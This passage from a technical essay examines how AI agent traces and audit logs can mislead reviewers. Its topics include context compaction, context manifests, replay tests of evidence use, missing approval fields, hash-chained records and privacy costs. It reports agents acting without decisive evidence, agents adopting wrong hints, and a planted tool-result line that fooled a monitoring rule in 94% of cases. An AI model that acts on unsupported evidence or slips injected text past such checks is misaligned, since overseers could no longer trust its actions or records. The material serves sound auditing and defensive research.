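It is less clear how much the cuts hurt the agent's answers. In a controlled test, the agent named the right culprit in 15 of 15 runs with the cuts and 14 of 15 without them. It made a median of 68 tool calls with the cuts and 53 without, apparently because it looked elsewhere for the missing evidence. In the production recording, the agent had no obvious other way to find the answer. It was right in 0 of 5 runs with the cuts and 3 of 6 without them, but these are too few runs to establish how much the cuts hurt.

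Harnesses also remove results that the model has already read. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes an option that deletes the oldest tool results once a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens. By default, it keeps the latest three results and replaces each deleted one with a placeholder. LangChain, a widely used agent framework, has a similar option called *ClearToolUsesEdit* with the same defaults.

Anthropic's servers delete results from the context, but the developer's copy of the conversation stays complete. A log built from that copy will include results that were no longer in the context when the agent acted. The server clears the oldest results first and reports how many it cleared, so a reviewer can usually work out which ones were removed if the harness saved those reports.

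Another method is compaction, in which the harness replaces older parts of the context with a summary or a selection. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that the model no longer receives whatever compaction discards. This can include instructions as well as evidence. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a tool-using model followed a user's side constraint in 31.8% of tests after compaction, and in 99.7% when researchers added the constraint back after the compacted text.

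Text selected to answer one question may also omit what is needed to answer a later one. In an example from *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later* (2026), the first question is whether the poet Pushkin was a published and recognised author. The compaction method keeps the sentences that answer it and deletes the ones about his transfer from the capital in 1820, which answer the next question. An investigating agent runs the same risk whenever it changes its hypothesis. If the harness summarised the payments investigation while the agent still suspected the card network, the summary might omit the database timeouts.

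A context manifest records what the model was given. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime that writes one for every call to the model. The manifest lists each stored item, whether the runtime included it, and why. For example, the runtime might omit an item because it didn't match a filter or didn't fit the token budget. The manifest also records whether the text was verbatim, compacted or truncated.

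Suppose the payments investigation had grown long enough for the harness to trim it. The manifest for the model call that led to the restart might look like this:

```
model call 12   14:26:28   agent-7
  result 1  search_log           omitted   reason=token_budget
  result 2  read_log             included  truncated
  result 3  list_open_payments   included  compacted
  result 4  read_log             included  verbatim
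```

The retrieval trace contains an empty list of payments from 14:21:40, but the manifest shows that the model had only a compacted version of that list when it decided to act. If the compacted version read "no payments in progress", without the time, the model may have had no way to tell that the list was nearly five minutes old.

Zhang's manifests keep only sizes, labels and a hash (a short fingerprint of the text), so a reviewer can't read the compacted text unless the harness also stores it or the whole prompt. A manifest is also wrong if something changes the prompt after the harness writes the manifest, as Anthropic's servers may do. An omitted result may still have influenced the agent, because the model may have written down a conclusion from it in an earlier message that stayed in the context.

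### Evidence that made no difference

A model may have a result in its context but base its decision on something else, such as a hint in the request, a stored memory or something it learned in training. It may still cite the result as its reason. Wang and colleagues note in their survey of agent traces that a false memory can cause an action even though it is not evidence for anything. Researchers test whether a result influenced a decision by removing or changing the result and observing whether the agent behaves differently.

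Lin and colleagues did this with 43 cases from their benchmark in which an agent had to gather evidence and carry out one action. Making one decisive record unavailable reduced how often three agents acted by 37.2 to 45.2 percentage points, but they still acted in about half of the runs. For 22 of the cases, the researchers also prepared a version in which one field contradicted the action. This reduced action more, by 54.5 to 70.0 points.

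A quick look at the trace would not have revealed most of the unsupported actions. In 65 of the 66 runs where an agent acted without the decisive record, it called the tool that should have returned that record, though not necessarily before acting.

Lin and colleagues then kept the tool responses the same and varied how they presented the gap. The table shows how many of the 43 runs ended in an action.

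| What the agent received | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GLM-5.2 | Qwen3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive record missing | 23 | 20 | 23 |
| Same, with the relevant tool responses gathered for the agent | 18 | 14 | 13 |
| Same as the first row, with a claim by the requester that the record had been checked and was fine | 6 | 10 | 6 |

The requester's claim had a statistically clear effect on all three models, while gathering the responses had one only on Qwen3.8-Flash. The claim was reassuring, yet it made the agents more cautious, possibly because it drew their attention to the missing record. A general warning that missing evidence doesn't imply safety had no detectable effect. The agents' decisions depended partly on the wording of the request, so the trace should include the request as well as the queries.

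An agent can also take its answer from the request. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) measured how often search agents adopted a wrong hint. The hint raised the share of runs giving the wrong answer it suggested from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron. In eight of the ten Qwen3.5 runs that gave the hinted answer, the search returned the page with the correct evidence, but the agent opened it in only three. A reviewer who checked only whether that page appeared in the search results would have passed all eight. None of the 21 Nemotron runs that gave the hinted answer retrieved the page.

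Retrieved evidence can still matter to the answer. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compares agents on 366 questions where some found the key evidence and others didn't. Those that found it answered correctly 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%. The agents that found the evidence may also have been better in other ways, but a gap this large is hard to explain unless the evidence mattered.

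A researcher can test whether a retrieved result affected a decision by running the same decision with and without that result. *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable* (2026) does this at 10,000 points in recorded searches. The two versions have the same history, reasoning and query, but one leaves out the passages the agent had just retrieved. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) tests only documents that the log lists as shown to the agent, since a document the agent never saw can't have influenced it. It also turns off random sampling so that fewer differences between runs come from chance.

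A reviewer could test the payments restart similarly by replaying the investigation 20 times from saved results, but with `list_open_payments` returning three open payments instead of none. If the agent restarted the server every time, the empty list probably had little effect on its decision.

Removing a result is a weaker test than contradicting it, because the agent may find the same fact elsewhere. In another experiment by Sehgal and colleagues, the cuts removed the culprit from every process listing. The agent still named it in 15 of 15 runs because it also appeared near the top of other tables. This doesn't show that the agent would have ignored a process listing that included the culprit.

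Replays also require the original model, which the provider may have withdrawn, and they show how the agent tends to behave rather than what happened in the original run. A reviewer can usually judge a single action without a replay, by checking whether the evidence supported it. The agent's reliance on that evidence matters more to someone deciding whether to trust the agent with future restarts.

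### Missing fields and discarded results

An accurate trace can still lack information the reviewer needs. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) checked recorded agent runs from three safety benchmarks against general rules, including one that an irreversible action needs an earlier approval. The replayed logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, according to Shah and Kathrotia (2026) in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*.

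Explicit approvals appeared in none of 6,899 runs from AgentDojo, 6 of 483 from STAC and 2 of 571 from R-Judge. The logs recorded the order of the calls but not their times. When a log contains no approvals, a rule that requires one flags every action of a risky type. In a set of AgentDojo runs, the rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs.

The finding describes benchmark logs and may not hold for agents in everyday use. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message and the agent then works alone, so nobody can approve its actions. Kekatos and colleagues also examined 1,980 runs from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents must get a customer's confirmation before changing a record. In 52.5% of those runs, the customer gave permission before the change. The permission was in the conversation text, so a log of tool calls alone would not have shown it.

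Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve fields for every event: timestamp, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval identifier, session identifier, state before, state after, and trust domain, which marks how much to trust the data's origin. They argue that this adds little overhead because the harness has all the information when it makes a call.

Without timestamps, the reviewer of the payments restart could not have told that the list of open payments was out of date.

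Some failures happen outside tool calls. Shah and Kathrotia built a logger that also records when the harness summarises the context, writes to memory, restores an earlier state or hands work to another agent. They tested it on 240 runs, half of them with planted faults, such as a summary that dropped a constraint or an approval that the agent reused after a restore. A log of tool calls alone exposed 16.7% of the faults, and the fuller record exposed 98.3%, with no false alarms. The planted faults were of the kinds the logger was designed to catch, so the result is a poor guide to how many real faults it would miss.

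Other systems, including Azure SRE Agent, record a call but discard the full result. The saved conversation may keep summaries or excerpts of the results, and the agent keeps lasting notes on symptoms, causes and fixes, according to Microsoft's *Security Overview* as of June 2026. A reviewer can therefore read a summary of the log lines but can't check whether it left out lines that pointed to another cause.

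Repeating a query can't replace a stored copy of the result if the source has changed. The method in *CliffCompaction* (2026) drops tool results longer than 500 characters from the context and keeps the calls, on the assumption that the agent can repeat a call if it needs the text again. That is reasonable for a file that nobody edits, but `list_open_payments` returns only the payments that are open when it runs, so running it tomorrow won't show which ones were open at 14:21:40 today. Similarly, taking a new screenshot won't recover an earlier one if the screen has changed.

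Some systems store a hash of the result instead of its text. The same text always produces the same hash, and changing one character produces a different one. If someone has a copy of the result, the reviewer can hash it and check whether it matches the original. But a hash can't be turned back into log lines, so without a copy the reviewer can't recover what the result said.

### Changes to the record

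Someone may alter a complete record after the event, perhaps to hide a mistake. Nian and colleagues define four levels of protection.

| Level | Name | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Someone can change an entry without anyone detecting it |
| 1 | Append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no hash links them together |
| 2 | Hash-chained | Each entry depends on the hash of the one before, so changing one breaks the links that follow |
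| 3 | Signed | A digital signature lets an outsider check the record without relying on the system that produced it |

They found tamper-evident or cryptographic protection in only two of the approaches they surveyed.

In a hash chain, each hash combines the current entry *e* with the previous hash:

*h*<sub>i</sub> = H(*h*<sub>i−1</sub>, *e*<sub>i</sub>)

A toy hash chain starts from 0 and computes each new hash by multiplying the previous one by 3, adding the number in the entry and keeping the last two digits. Suppose the agent's third query had found two open payments.

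| Entry | Number recorded | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. `search_log`, lines returned | 20 | 3 × 0 + 20 = 20 | 20 |
| 2. `read_log`, lines returned | 41 | 3 × 20 + 41 = 101 | 01 |
| 3. `list_open_payments`, payments found | 2 | 3 × 1 + 2 = 5 | 05 |
| 4. `read_log`, lines returned | 38 | 3 × 5 + 38 = 53 | 53 |

Someone later changes the 2 to 0 to make the restart look justified. The third hash should now be 03, but the log still has 05. If the person corrects that too, the fourth hash should be 47, but the log has 53. To hide the change, the person would have to recalculate every hash from the third to the end of the log, and a reviewer who had kept a copy of the last one, 53, would still notice. Real systems use a function such as SHA-256, because in the toy version it is easy to find a different entry with the same hash.

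Deleting entries from the end is harder to detect. If someone removes the last of four entries, the remaining three are still consistent with one another. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) points out this weakness and recommends both using append-only storage and regularly publishing the latest hash somewhere independent.

Muruaga also requires the harness to commit the record before the action runs. A gateway outside the model checks each proposed action, then saves an entry with the action, its context, the identity behind it, the policy version and the decision. If the gateway can't reach the record store, it refuses the action. An agent therefore can't act without leaving an entry, as long as every action has to go through the gateway. The gateway's checks took at most 0.24 milliseconds in 99% of measurements on an idle machine, excluding network delays.

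An entry written before an action can't include the outcome, so the harness needs to add it afterwards. Zhang's *Agent libOS* saves the intended operation, makes the call, and then records whether it succeeded, failed or had an unknown outcome. If the system crashes partway through, it doesn't repeat the operation on the assumption that it never happened. A harness could apply a similar rule to evidence by saving each query result before passing it to the model.

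The drawback is that the agent stops working whenever the record store fails. An agent that investigates outages may be unavailable just when people need it. The store should therefore not depend on the systems under investigation.

These protections can show that nobody changed an entry after the harness wrote it, but not that the entry was true or that the harness recorded every event. *Towards ProofWeave* (Lupo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges these limits in its own design.

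An attacker may also get false text into the record through an ordinary tool result. Kekatos and colleagues tested a rule that flags a bank transfer unless the payee appears in earlier account data. When they planted one line that looked like an account entry, the rule missed 94% of the transfers it would otherwise have flagged. When they changed the rule to trust a payee only if it was returned by a lookup the agent had made, the planted line no longer worked, and the rule flagged no more harmless runs than before. A bounded query log can support this check because it ties each result to the query that produced it. The check would still fail if the attacker controlled the tool that answers the lookup.

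### The cost of keeping what an agent read

Records without the full text take little space. In Shah and Kathrotia's test, they averaged 524 bytes, so a run with a thousand of them would take up about half a megabyte. A million such runs a day would take up about half a terabyte.

Storing the returned text can take much more space. A SAURON session with three criteria allows 200 queries, each returning up to 24,000 characters, so a full copy of the results could reach about 5 megabytes. That is still modest, and the caps make it predictable. An agent with a shell has no such limit unless the builder adds one. Screenshots are far larger, and Shah and Kathrotia estimate that a thousand would take hundreds of megabytes or even gigabytes.

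Privacy is probably the more serious problem. An agent investigating failed payments may read names, addresses and card numbers, and a complete trace collects them all in one place. Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a constraint on how a system collects, keeps and redacts evidence. Wang and colleagues list privacy-aware auditing as an open problem in their survey.

ProofWeave, the system that Lupo and colleagues describe, keeps raw prompts, credentials and full source files out of its permanent record by default and stores hashes and encrypted references to them instead. Using assumed record sizes, the researchers estimate that this reduces storage from 0.79 to 0.15 mebibytes per project.

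A plain hash doesn't always hide a short value. A three-digit card security code has only 1,000 possibilities, so anyone could hash them all and see which one matches. Shah and Kathrotia therefore suggest hashing identifiers with a secret key, so that nobody without the key can compute the hashes. They would keep any full text that reviewers need in a separate store with encryption or restricted access.

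Keeping the text separate also makes it easier to delete. Removing a customer's address from a hash chain would break the chain, but if the chain contains only a keyed hash, the company can delete the address from the other store without breaking it. A reviewer could then confirm that the agent had received a result at a certain time, but could no longer check what the result contained.

A company can avoid some of this trade-off by having its query interface remove card numbers before returning a result. It can then keep an exact copy of what the agent read without storing the numbers again.
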